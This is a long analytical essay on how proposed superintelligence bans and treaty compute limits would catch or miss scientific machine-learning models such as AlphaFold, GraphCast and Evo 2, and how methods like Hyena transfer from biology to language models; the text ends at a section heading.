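# Scientific machine learning under a ban on AI research: what would be caught, and what could hide

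## What would a ban on AI research forbid?

Scientific machine learning is machine learning used to predict, simulate or design things in a field of science, such as the shape of a protein, next week's weather or the stability of a crystal. Artificial superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two have little in common as products, but they share methods, because the people who model proteins and the people who build chatbots train their models in much the same way. Since 2025, researchers and legislators have proposed several plans to halt the development of superintelligence by treaty or statute, and one of the most detailed would restrict research on AI methods as well as AI systems and chips. Such a restriction could stop work on proteins or storms that nobody wanted to stop. An exemption for science might avoid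 this, but it would also give anyone still working on general AI a reason to call their work science.

### Models, training and methods

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters, so engineers don't have to write the model's behaviour as rules. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many more examples.

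The architecture specifies which quantities the function combines, and in what order. The best-known architecture is the transformer, which a Google team introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's large language models. In a transformer, each piece of the input (a word, say) can draw on information from other pieces through an operation called attention. A developer also chooses how to select and prepare the data, and an optimiser, which is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes. These are all methods. The difference between a method and a model made with it matters for law, because a model is a particular file that an inspector can test or delete, while a method is an idea that can be written down in a few pages and used by anyone who reads them.

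Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly the number of operations needed to process one example multiplied by the number of examples, so it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and the largest need thousands of specialised chips, which regulators can count. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute.

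### Why some proposals restrict research too

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at C operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken C × r^t operations at the start. If r is 2, five years of legal research let a run at the cap achieve what would once have taken 32 times as much compute.

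In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that a cap on compute will not pause AI development, because better algorithms and training data will keep raising capability under the cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for acting on this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their model treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, is named after their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

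The most obvious worry for Scher and colleagues is that a regime that counts chips would slowly erode. As methods improve (about threefold a year, on the historical estimate they use), the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also jump, which gives inspectors little warning. They credit the transformer alone with around two years' worth of progress. Some approach other than deep learning (the training of many-layered networks, on which modern AI development rests) might also succeed with far less compute, and a regime that counts chips would miss it.

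The arithmetic is correct, but r is not fixed. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which take compute, so a cap would presumably slow algorithmic progress too, though it is hard to say by how much. The case for restricting research requires only that some progress continues under the cap and compounds over the halt, which Scher and colleagues expect could last decades.

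They support restricting research reluctantly, calling it controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be "somewhat broad within AI". Scientific machine learning is hard to place on either side of that line, because it uses AI methods for purposes outside AI.

### What scientific machine learning looks like

AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind laboratory published in 2021, predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape. The model takes as input the chain's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, which help because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. It outputs the positions of the protein's atoms in space, with a confidence estimate for each part of the chain. DeepMind trained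 the model mainly on experimentally measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and the training error grew with the distance between predicted and measured positions. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, which is also the central operation in the transformer.

GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, each recording temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights and at points all over the globe. It predicts the snapshot for six hours later. A forecaster feeds that output back in as the newest input, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. The training data came from a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so the correct answer for each example was what the atmosphere had done next.

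The third example is a model of the forces between atoms, which a simulation can use to work out how a material melts or how a drug molecule bends. Quantum-mechanical calculations give these forces accurately but slowly. A machine-learned interatomic potential, such as a model in the MACE family, approximates them much faster. It takes the element and position of every atom and outputs the energy E of the arrangement. The force on atom i is then F_i = −∂E/∂x_i, the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position. Developers train the model on energies and forces from large numbers of quantum calculations. A simulator uses the trained model to compute the forces, moves each atom a tiny step, and repeats.

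These are all domain models, each of which learns from one field's data and gives only that field's kind of output. GraphCast cannot write a computer program, no matter how well it forecasts. A scientific language model, by contrast, is a large language model that a developer has trained further on scientific text and data and presents as a tool for science. Google made Minerva (2022), for example, by training an existing general language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Such a model still takes in and produces text, which can be about anything. A general-purpose model, one that can perform many unrelated tasks, also stays general-purpose when a chemist uses it to plan a synthesis or write analysis code. People call all of these models "AI for science", so the phrase is a poor guide to what a given model can do.

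### The proposals and where they stand

None of the proposals had become law by December 2026. The MIRI draft agreement, from November 2025, is probably the furthest from adoption. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the controls. Its authors admit that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes a path towards it that starts with smaller steps, such as each country tracking its domestic chips and research.

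In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place, and set prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill arrived amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Its prospects were still poor, because Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump opposed restrictions. The day before the bill was introduced, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.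 The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. According to a critical article in the magazine Reason, he called for a "skinny bill" against it in the new Congress in an interview released on 11 November, and thought it might even attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the September bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in late September that Representative Ro Khanna also planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

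The British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government did not think it was the right approach. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law. Parliament listed its second reading for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of going much further without government support.

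### Systems, training runs and research

How much scientific work a ban could touch depends on what kind of thing it forbids.

A ban on systems depends on what a model can do. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the announcement, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time the bill was introduced, the definition had narrowed to exceeding human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures better than any person could from the sequence alone, but that is one domain, so it falls well outside both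 definitions. A weather model is even further from the British definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes this definition from the UK bill as introduced, and it matches ControlAI's draft.

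The bills' lists of lesser capabilities could catch domain models. The American bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. In the sponsors' release, Casar named the capacity to develop biochemical weapons among the capabilities the bill would halt. Depending on the definition, that might describe a protein-design tool as well as a chatbot. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines the corresponding capability more carefully. It counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction, so a design tool that a chemist steers at every step would seem to fall outside that definition.

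Scientists could also lose the general-purpose models they use. The first trait on the American list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have claimed that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The article in Reason argues that the list would therefore outlaw systems that leading laboratories already have. That seems right based on the sponsors' own description, though a court might read "automate" more strictly than they do.

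A limit on training runs applies according to how much compute they use, whatever the model is for. The MIRI draft agreement would forbid runs above one threshold and require approval and monitoring above a lower one, though the technical body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes. This kind of limit can stop a large scientific model, but it does not stop a group from inventing new methods if its runs stay small.

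Only a ban on research restricts methods directly, and the MIRI draft agreement is the only one of these proposals with an explicit ban. Article VIII, as MIRI summarises it, covers training methods for general-purpose systems that would greatly raise capability or cut the compute required. It also covers more efficient AI chips and training spread across many sites, because these would make the agreement harder to verify. Signatories would prohibit some of this work outright, and the technical body would review and monitor some of it. The article expressly permits narrow applications, including scientific discovery. However, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that medium-scale training runs use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist, and they would treat any novel method as evidence that restricted research had taken place. A weather model big enough to need approval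 might therefore fail inspection because its architecture is new, even if its purpose is lawful.

Bans on self-improvement fall somewhere between bans on systems and bans on research. They leave human researchers free but forbid machines from doing the research for them. ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research and development, which includes AI systems designing, training or testing other AI systems with material autonomy. The draft defines an "AI system" broadly, as anything that can adapt its behaviour to inputs in ways its developers did not fully specify, so a weather model arguably qualifies. An institute that built an agent to design better weather models by itself could therefore commit this offence. In its defence, the institute could argue that the offence concerns objectives that make superintelligence more likely. But it could not claim that the work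 was an adjunct to research for other purposes, because ControlAI rules out that defence for anyone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence or facilitating it.

The scope of the American pause on "advanced AI development" is harder to determine because the sponsors' summaries do not define the phrase. It might cover only the training of large models, or a good deal of method research as well. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objected on the day of the announcement that the proposal "clearly goes too far", though he wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

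### Overbreadth and relabelling

Nobody behind these proposals says they want to stop science. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban is "not about AI in general", which he calls vital for science among other things. A rule can still forbid more or less than its authors intended.

Overbreadth means prohibiting scientific work that the ban's drafters did not mean to stop. Suppose six hydrologists want to forecast floods from fifty years of hourly river readings. They devise an architecture that copies the branching of the river network, so that each gauge draws only on the gauges upstream. This saves them most of their compute, but the architecture is useless for anything not structured like a river network. An inspector sees that it is not on the approved list, takes this as a sign of restricted research, and halts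 the project.

Relabelling is the error of letting work on general AI proceed because someone describes it as science. Suppose a company registers a model for "materials discovery". A twentieth of the training data describes crystals. The rest is computer code, web text and reasoning exercises, which the company says the model needs in order to read papers and talk to chemists. The regulator grants the exemption. The model suggests a few promising alloys, but it also writes software and plans long projects as well as any general-purpose model of its size, and the company now knows how to train the next one.

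The first story is much harder to judge if the hydrologists' shortcut turns out to work on text after all. Stopping them then wouldn't clearly be overbreadth, because a research ban is meant to prevent cheaper training for general AI. Letting them continue wouldn't be a case of relabelling either, because they described their work truthfully. The danger here is transfer, the use in general AI of a method first developed or proved in scientific machine learning, which can happen without anyone lying to a regulator.

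## Which scientific models would the proposed limits catch?

The six hydrologists with the flood model would probably never be inspected if compute were the only test. Fifty years of hourly readings from a thousand river gauges come to about 440 million numbers. If their model has ten million parameters and goes through those readings a hundred times, training takes roughly 3 × 10^18 operations. That is several thousand times fewer than the smallest run that the MIRI draft agreement would put under inspection. The draft's ban on research could still apply to them, because it covers methods regardless of the size of a run. Its compute limits apply to much bigger projects, and only a few kinds of scientific model are that big.

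### The limits in the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which normally means further training after a model's main training. Their draft agreement also counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP and these ceilings. They could train any model below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.

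Before a training run starts, the developer would have to open all the training code and data to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A European weather centre that wanted to train a large forecasting model in Bologna would therefore need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. A group of hospitals training a model on patient records would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to those records. The draft includes safeguards against copying, but the technical body could turn down the run if the hospitals withheld too much.

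The technical body's whitelist of methods would apply to every run above 10^22. Scher and colleagues define methods broadly, to include architectures, optimisers, and ways of selecting data, generating data and splitting the work between chips. A new scheme for choosing which proteins to train on could therefore count as a new method.

These numbers are the same for every field, and Article IV, which contains them, has no standing exception for narrow models. It allows the technical body to authorise "carveouts" for particular activities, and names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carveout can permit a run above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24. Weather and materials modelling would have to qualify as other activities that the technical body's Director-General considers safe, and the United States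 or China could veto the decision. It's unclear whether a carveout would also lift the whitelist requirement, because the paragraph on carveouts covers only size and approval, and the next one confines every run above 10^22 to listed techniques.

Under the draft's definitions, the coalition would assume that any unauthorised development in breach of these limits aims at artificial superintelligence. That would be a strange assumption about a genome model, but the draft does not distinguish scientific models from others.

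Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they use training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban at 10^24 operations because they expect a dangerous model to need more than that with current algorithms, which leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. This is slightly less compute than was used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. They set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 because models of that size have so far seemed innocuous, and because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. These reasons are reasonable evidence about language models, but much weaker evidence about what a model trained only on wind, temperature and humidity data could do with 10^24 operations.

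### The American trigger

The training compute threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill is ten times the one in the MIRI draft's ban. The bill's one-page summary leaves "advanced AI development" undefined, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the longer section-by-section summary covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Once the pause ended, companies building these systems would need a charter. They would also need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

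A scientific language model might reach 10^25 because of the general model it was built on. If the count includes that model's training, a chemistry group that adapts a very large open model would be working on an advanced AI system, however little compute the group adds.

The bill also lists precursor traits, which the sponsors' descriptions don't tie to a minimum amount of compute. Roll Call reported the weapons trait as a capacity to "uplift" weapon design, which a protein-design tool might have even if it could not design a weapon by itself. The 10^25 compute limit alone would restrict science much less.

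### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. A token is one unit of input, such as a word fragment or a letter of DNA. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token.

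Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, released in 2025, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its architecture differs from a standard transformer, but the estimate still works reasonably well. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, so

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24.

This is more than twice the MIRI draft's ceiling and about three-quarters of what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

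The formula greatly underestimates the compute used to train AlphaFold 2. The model has about 93 million parameters, and DeepMind trained it on roughly ten million examples, most of them cropped to 256 amino acids. Treating each amino acid as a token gives about 2 × 10^18 operations. The real figure is more than a thousand times higher, because AlphaFold 2 applies its parameters to every pair of amino acids and to many related sequences, and repeats the whole calculation several times. An inspector who relied on 6ND would approve almost any model with this kind of architecture. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters that work on each token. For very long inputs, the formula can also leave out much of the compute used by attention.

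The alternative is to estimate total operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves). The H100, an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, 10^23 in six months and 10^24 in five years.

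Scher and colleagues say that sixteen H100s would take around one week to reach 10^22. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have to run at full speed without interruption, which doesn't happen in practice. H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so they would take a week at 50% utilisation. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption in their cost estimates, so they probably used it here too. Scientific models often need more precise arithmetic than language models, so 18 days or longer is more realistic for them.

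Numerical precision also affects the legal count. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but doesn't specify how to convert between formats. If conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip performance, each 32-bit operation counts as two and each 64-bit operation as four. A materials model that uses 6 × 10^21 32-bit operations would then need approval, while a language model that uses the same number of 16-bit operations would not.

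The draft's definition of a training run also includes large hyperparameter searches. These searches train many versions of a model to compare hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers. If inspectors add up the compute for all the versions, a group that tries twenty settings at 6 × 10^20 each would cross 10^22 without training a large model.

### Where existing scientific models fall

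The estimates below use 6ND for models that resemble language models, except ESM3, where the figure is the developer's own. For the other models, the estimates use the hardware and training time that the developers reported, and assume 40% utilisation. Any of these hardware estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

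| Model | What it predicts | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (2023) | Forces between atoms | A few thousand A100-hours | 10^21 or so | 2 days | No approval needed |
| GenCast (2024) | Weather, as a range of forecasts | 32 TPU v5 chips, 5 days | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5 days | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structures | 64 TPU v3 chips, 11 days | 3 × 10^21 | 5 days | No approval needed |
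| Aurora (2024) | Weather, air pollution, waves | 32 A100s, 2.5 weeks | 6 × 10^21 | 11 days | Probably no approval needed |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather, as a single forecast | 32 TPU v4 chips, 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10^21 | 16 days | Close to the line |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Structures of proteins with other molecules | 256 A100s, about 20 days | 5.5 × 10^22 | 100 days | Approval and listed techniques |
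| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Protein sequences | 100 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 3 years | Approval and listed techniques |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein sequence, structure and function | Developer's figure | 1.07 × 10^24 | 5 years | Banned |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA sequences | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | 11 years | Banned |

None of these models comes near 10^25, so the American pause, as Stan describes it, would not have stopped any of them. Under the MIRI draft, the result depends heavily on the field. The two models above the ban threshold both learn from biological sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Sequence databases are enormous, so it is worth making these models larger. The Protein Data Bank holds only a few hundred thousand measured structures, and the detailed record of past weather covers several decades, so structure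 and weather models have had less to gain from size.

Most of these classifications would stay the same even if the estimates were substantially wrong. AlphaFold 2 and GenCast would be below 10^22 even if their chips had always run at full speed, and AlphaFold 3 would be above it even if its chips had run at a tenth of full speed. Aurora and GraphCast could be classified either way. ESM3 is only 7% over the ban threshold, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, could easily have stayed under it by training a slightly smaller version.

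But the technical body may propose new thresholds, and in an emergency the Director-General can change them immediately for thirty days. Scher and colleagues expect adjustments if algorithms keep improving despite the ban. If the body cut the monitoring threshold by a factor of three each year, to match the historical rate of progress in language models, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^21 after two years. AlphaFold 2 and all three weather models would then need approval, even though a weather model of a given size would be no more dangerous than before. Such steep cuts would be needed only if the research ban partly failed.

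### The limit on clusters

The draft's restriction on hardware would affect much more of science than its restriction on training. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and move them all. They would also have to update a register of the chips every 90 days and get approval before moving any to another site.

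Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly so that ordinary people would not break it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any individual owns that many, but university departments and research institutes often do. The draft's list of covered clusters includes three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, so three research groups that each keep one server in a shared basement would seem to be covered. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the limit, and a single server with eight Nvidia B200s does so on both speed and memory.

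"Every supercomputer" is also on that list. Scientists use these machines largely for work that involves no machine learning, such as simulating the climate from physical equations or running the quantum calculations that supply training data for models like MACE, but the same chips can also run machine learning. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their limits cover any large cluster that could be configured for AI, whatever its owner does with it. Inspectors could therefore visit a supercomputer even if the physicists using it have never trained a model.

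Separating the hardware would also be awkward. The draft asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with computers other than supporting equipment, because inspectors can monitor a simpler site more easily. Many scientific supercomputers combine a section of AI-capable chips with a large section of ordinary processors, and researchers move data between them. Parties only have to "aim" for this separation, so existing machines might be allowed to stay as they are.

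Training AlphaFold 2 would have needed no approval, but the chips would have had to be in a monitored facility because of their memory. DeepMind's 64 TPUs had 2,048 gigabytes, above the limit of 1,280, though only about half the computing capacity of sixteen H100s. Today a laboratory could avoid the monitoring requirement by training a model of the same size on sixteen H100s in under a week. For runs of up to 10^22 operations, staying under the cluster limit adds at most a few weeks to each run, provided the model fits in the available memory.

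### What new methods have gained for science

The history of protein structure prediction suggests that scientific models don't improve mainly through more data and larger runs, so a whitelist could matter. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how many amino acids are close to their true positions. In 2018 the first AlphaFold achieved a median of just under 60 on the hardest category of target. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved 87. The targets change each time, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gain is far too large to be due to chance differences in the targets.

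AlphaFold 2 improved on the first AlphaFold mainly because DeepMind changed the method, since the archive of known structures had not grown nearly enough in two years to explain the gain. The first AlphaFold used a network to estimate the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. In AlphaFold 2, attention layers pass information back and forth between the related sequences and a table of amino-acid pairs, and the network produces the atomic positions directly. DeepMind also had the model predict structures for proteins without known ones and trained it again on its confident predictions. When the researchers tested the model with components removed, they found that several mattered, so a regulator would have had to approve several new techniques together.

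In AlphaFold 3, diffusion replaced the part of the network that builds the structure. Diffusion starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step. This change helped the model handle drug-like molecules, which AlphaFold 2 could not handle. On a standard set of 428 protein–molecule pairs, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within two ångströms of the right position about 76% of the time. Vina, a widely used docking program, did so about 52% of the time, although it starts with the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 does not.

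Weather forecasting has a similar record. GraphCast beat the European Centre's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. But a single forecast doesn't show how likely a storm is, and models trained to minimise average error tend to blur the details. GenCast uses diffusion to generate many sharp, plausible forecasts. It beat the European Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, on 97% of 1,320 combinations. It seems to have needed less training compute than GraphCast, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a larger training run.

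In 2025 Google changed the method again, this time producing a range of forecasts by adding random noise to the network's parameters. The new model beat GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations tested. These percentages measure how often a model wins, not by how much, so they can't be added up. Google's results for tropical cyclones, which used the same approach, are easier to interpret. Its five-day predictions of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometres closer to the actual position than those of the European ensemble, and about as accurate as the ensemble's predictions for three and a half days ahead. Google said that forecasters have often needed more than a decade to gain a day and a half.

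As drafted, the whitelist would have applied to little of this work. AlphaFold 2 and GenCast were below 10^22 FLOP, and GraphCast probably was, so Article IV would have let DeepMind use any technique for them. AlphaFold 3 is the clear exception. Diffusion was already common in image generators by 2024, and a whitelist from that time might well have included it. If the technical body had approved diffusion in general, that might have covered AlphaFold 3, but if it had approved diffusion only as image generators use it, DeepMind would have had to wait for an amendment that either Washington or Beijing could block.

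The draft leaves this question open, and I would expect it to matter more than the exact position of the threshold.

How long it takes to list a technique also matters. AlphaFold 3 came three years after AlphaFold 2, so a one-year delay would have lasted a third of the time between them.

### The objection from lost benefits

Critics of a ban often argue that it would lead to the loss of lives and knowledge. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research (ITIF, 2026). He considers those benefits already tangible and the dangers largely speculative.

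ITIF was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors had released the bill's text. If the trigger is 10^25, the objection is weak for domain models, since even Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The objection is more serious for general-purpose models, which scientists use to write code, read papers and plan experiments. Under a pause, they would not get better ones until it ended.

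Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement preserves access to current AI. Researchers could still use and adapt Evo 2 and ESM3, although nobody could lawfully train them again from scratch without a carveout. By the 6ND estimate, the 10^23 FLOP ceiling on post-training would allow a further 420 billion letters of DNA for the largest Evo 2, or about 4% of its original training. Researchers could use 42 billion letters, about fourteen human genomes, without seeking approval. That is plenty to specialise the model in one group of organisms, but not to produce a much better one.

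The reply is fairly convincing for weather. Forecasters could retrain models of GenCast's size whenever they like and keep inventing methods at that scale, unless the separate research ban stopped them. The reply is weaker for biology, because the agreement would cap the largest sequence models at roughly their present size.

How much biology would lose depends on whether larger models are better, and the evidence is mixed. On ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, the 15-billion-parameter version of Meta's ESM-2 does slightly worse than the 650-million-parameter version. But when EvolutionaryScale gave ESM3 further training to design new proteins and tested it on difficult problems, the largest version solved about two-thirds of them and the smallest about a fifth. If that pattern continued, a ceiling of 10^24 would hold back drug and enzyme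 design, and the loss would grow over a halt that might last decades.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. ITIF doubts that the danger is nearly that well established. Measuring protein models will not settle that disagreement.

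## How do methods built for science reach general AI?

Methods built for science can reach general AI even when the scientific model itself never leaves its field. Evo 2's developers needed an architecture that could take in a million letters of DNA at once, and almost nothing in the one they chose is specific to DNA. They published it with its training code, and anyone building a language model can use both. An inspector who judged Evo 2 by its output would see no threat, because it cannot write a sentence. How much the science contributed varies a lot from case to case, and sometimes it was very little.

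### Reading a million letters of DNA

The activity of a gene can depend on DNA hundreds of thousands of letters away, and a change to a single letter can cause disease. A genome model therefore has to process very long sequences while keeping each letter separate. Attention is badly suited to this because it compares every position with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A thousand letters need about half a million comparisons, and a million letters need about 500 billion.

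An architecture called Hyena replaces most of these comparisons with convolutions. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs, with weights that depend only on how far back each input is. The list of weights is called the filter. With a filter of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output at position 10 is 0.5 times the input at position 10, plus 0.3 times the input at 9, plus 0.2 times the input at 8. Because the same filter applies at every position, a standard algorithm (the fast Fourier transform) can compute the convolution in roughly L log L steps for a sequence of length L, even when the filter is as long as the sequence. For a million letters, that is tens of millions of steps.

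A plain convolution ignores content, since its weights depend on distance alone. Hyena gets round this by multiplying. From the input it computes three sequences, q, k and v, each with a short convolution. It multiplies k by v at every position, applies a long filter h to the product, and multiplies the result by q:

y_t = q_t × Σ_{s≤t} h_{t−s} k_s v_s.

If k is close to zero at some position, the layer ignores the input there. The output therefore depends on what the inputs are as well as where they are in the sequence.

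Hyena began in language modelling. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reported that Hyena matched the quality of a GPT-style transformer on a large collection of text with 20% fewer operations. Four months later, *HyenaDNA* (2023) applied the method to the human genome. Its model learned to predict the next letter and could read a million letters at once, 500 times as many as earlier genome models based on full attention. It trained up to 160 times as fast as transformers on similar tasks, according to *CodonMoE* (2025), a paper on models of messenger RNA.

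The method then moved back and forth between language modeling and biology. In December 2023, the company Together, which had supplied the computing for HyenaDNA, released the language model StripedHyena, which combined Hyena layers with some attention. Biologists and computer scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used this architecture for the DNA model Evo in 2024, then redesigned it for Evo 2.

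*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned version, StripedHyena 2. Ku and colleagues found that most layers don't need a filter as long as the sequence. Some layers use filters of only four to seven weights, which pick up local patterns. Others use about 128 weights that fade with distance, and only the remaining convolutions cover the whole sequence. Each model also keeps five attention layers. Much of the speed comes from how the calculation fits the chips. AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, but convolutions normally break down into many small operations. Ku and colleagues made groups of channels (the separate numbers that the model stores at each position) share a filter, which let them rewrite the short and medium convolutions as matrix multiplications.

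On a cluster of H100s, StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the team's own optimised transformer, and 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the previous generation of hybrids. It also predicted DNA better. The team trained several seven-billion-parameter models on 400 billion letters each and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next letter. Random guessing among DNA's four letters scores 4. The version with attention in every block scored 3.09, and the version with all three kinds of convolution scored 2.83.

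The speed result should transfer to language models much better than the quality result. Chips do the same arithmetic whether a token stands for a letter of DNA or a piece of a word, so a language developer could expect a similar speed-up for models of the same size and sequences of the same length. But DNA perplexity is weak evidence of how well a model would handle text. Writing and programming often require a model to recall an exact name or number from thousands of words earlier, and many alternatives to attention have done badly at this. Ku and colleagues also claim an advantage on data split into single bytes or characters, whereas most language models read longer word fragments.

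Developers of general AI have only partly adopted these methods. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes language models from Liquid AI that run on personal devices and combine short gated convolutions with a few attention layers. On ordinary processors they run up to twice as fast as models of similar size, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version scores 82% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' layers look a lot like the short-filter version of Hyena, and two of Ku's co-authors list Liquid AI as an affiliation.

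That suggests, but doesn't establish, that the design came from the DNA work. Liquid AI says it found the architecture through an automated search for designs that were fast on real devices, and such a search could have arrived at short convolutions without the DNA work. The larger hybrid language models of 2024, such as Jamba and Zamba, used a different alternative to attention. No leading laboratory has said that its main model uses Hyena, though most no longer publish their architectures.

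### Removing noise

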